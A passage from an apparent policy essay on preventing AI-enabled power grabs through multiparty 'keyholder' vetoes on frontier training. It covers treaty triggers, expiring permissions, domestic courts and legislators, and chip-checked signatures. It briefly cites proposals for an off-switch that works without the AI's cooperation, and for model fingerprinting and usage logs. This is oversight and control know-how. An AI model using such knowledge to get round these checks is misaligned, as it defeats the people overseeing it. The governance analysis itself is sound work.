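Keyholders might also leave the unpleasant work to each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure. One flaw can disable all the guards, guards shirk when they expect others to act, and extra guards encourage people to take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three reasons. If each of five governments refused only 10% of plots because it expected another to object, together they would stop 41%, about as many as one diligent government.

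### Rules agreed in advance

A treaty could instead leave the keys where they are but limit the keyholders' discretion. It might list public events after which a keyholder must refuse further frontier runs. Past seizures of power give some idea of which power grabs such triggers would detect.

| Trigger | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A leader stays after his term ends | The Gambia, 2017 | Any seizure in mid-term |
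| The government closes or suspends the legislature | Peru 1992, Russia 1993, Tunisia 2021 | Sweden 1772, where the riksdag voted with troops around it |
| The government defies its highest court | Russia 1993 | A leader who has filled the court with allies |

Publishing the trigger would soften the backlash and let the plotter know what to expect. But the triggering events come late, and a leader who weakens his opponents over several years, as in Hungary, might never cause one.

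Somebody also has to certify that a power grab has happened. MacAskill's draft treaty would let an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived, but has no clause on who decides that a member's government has become illegitimate. Past coups suggest that foreign governments would be slow to decide. A domestic court has better standing, but the plotter can intimidate or replace its judges.

Automatic expiry avoids part of this problem. Permission for frontier training could expire every few months unless the country's own legislature renewed it. A president who closed Congress would then lose his permission without anyone having to accuse him of a coup, and Beijing would only have to respect the expiry.

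The drawback is that lawful legislatures also miss deadlines, as Congress did in 2025 when it let government funding lapse for 43 days. The expiry should therefore cover frontier training but not the models that hospitals and businesses already use. A president could still obtain the vote at gunpoint, as Gustav III did.

The treaty could also allow refusal only on stated grounds, with consent automatic if the keyholder named none within a set period. Intelsat had a similar rule for some decisions. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, so that the Europeans could not block a decision forever. A deadline would stop a rival from delaying honest projects by doing nothing, but it would also remove the delay that an undecided rival might impose on a plotter.

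The list of grounds would be hard to agree on. Aarne and Petrie want any such agreement to cover only genuine threats to international security, so Beijing could not cite a self-coup unless the treaty counted it as such a threat. They also note that if every party must approve a new rule, the party most tolerant of risk decides whether it passes. If negotiators left out a coup clause at the start, perhaps to satisfy Beijing, they would probably never be able to add one.

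### Keyholders inside the country

Courts, legislators and regulators could also hold keys. They would have a much clearer motive than a rival to block a power grab, because a dictator would take away their power and perhaps their freedom. Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators and independent auditors as keyholders in a domestic version of multiparty control.

| Keyholder | Why it might refuse a plotter | What it would know | How the plotter could press it |
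|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | To defend the law and their own authority | Little, until someone brings a case | Ignore rulings, appoint allies |
| Legislature | The opposition would lose its chance to govern | Often little about secret projects | Suspend it, or rely on a loyal majority |
| Agencies | Duty, and fear of later prosecution | The most technical detail | Dismiss their heads |
| Allied governments | Fear of an unchecked superpower | Shared intelligence | Threaten to withdraw protection |
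| Rival government | Fear of the winner, if it is worse than the present government | Chip data and spies | Offer concessions |

In Forethought's study, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose domestic checks that cover much more than training runs. Under their proposals, no one person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers or need the approval of several senior officials, and a court might be able to veto them. Davidson and his coauthors also consider banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's cooperation. Unlike a training veto, these rules would apply to robots and models that already exist.

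Under these arrangements, AI companies would give different teams control over different stages of development, and take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others could tell if anyone altered it. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need approval from more people, which amounts to a small domestic veto. Legislators from all major parties would receive information about what the best models can do, and allied nations would ideally oversee any centralised project.

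Current checks on government use of AI have serious gaps. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that legislatures often lack access and expertise, and that government contracts often bar AI companies from keeping the data they would need to spot abuse. It also says that South Korean commanders who refused orders after the 2024 declaration of martial law probably prevented a worse outcome. Among other measures, it proposes complete logs of the government's AI use and software that reports suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee.

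A private company is a weak keyholder. Anthropic sold its models to the US government under terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that governments will become less willing to accept a supplier's veto once they can't do without its models.

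Chinese officials would know less about a US power grab than an American regulator would, and care less about stopping it than an American judge would, but the president cannot dismiss or arrest them. He cannot dismiss or arrest allied officials either, though most allied governments need US protection.

A treaty could protect domestic keyholders by using the rival's immunity to pressure from inside their country. Each country would name the institutions that must sign off on its frontier AI runs. The US might name a court and the leaders of both parties in Congress, while China might name the Politburo's Standing Committee. The chips would check the signatures, and neither country could change its list without the other's consent. Beijing could protect the American keyholders by refusing to change the list, without having to decide whether an American president was legitimate.

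The president could still force the named people to sign, or offer Beijing something in return for accepting a new list. But a request to remove Congress from the list would look much more suspicious than a routine request for a training run, and Beijing could publish it. Xi might refuse such a treaty because it would give his colleagues a formal check on him.

The hardware for these arrangements is years away. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the controls that treaties need most are also the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. If chipmakers started now, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, several years after Kokotajlo expects AI to have automated AI research. Congress could require several signatures for government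 training runs much sooner, using ordinary law and software, but the president's own officials would run the software.
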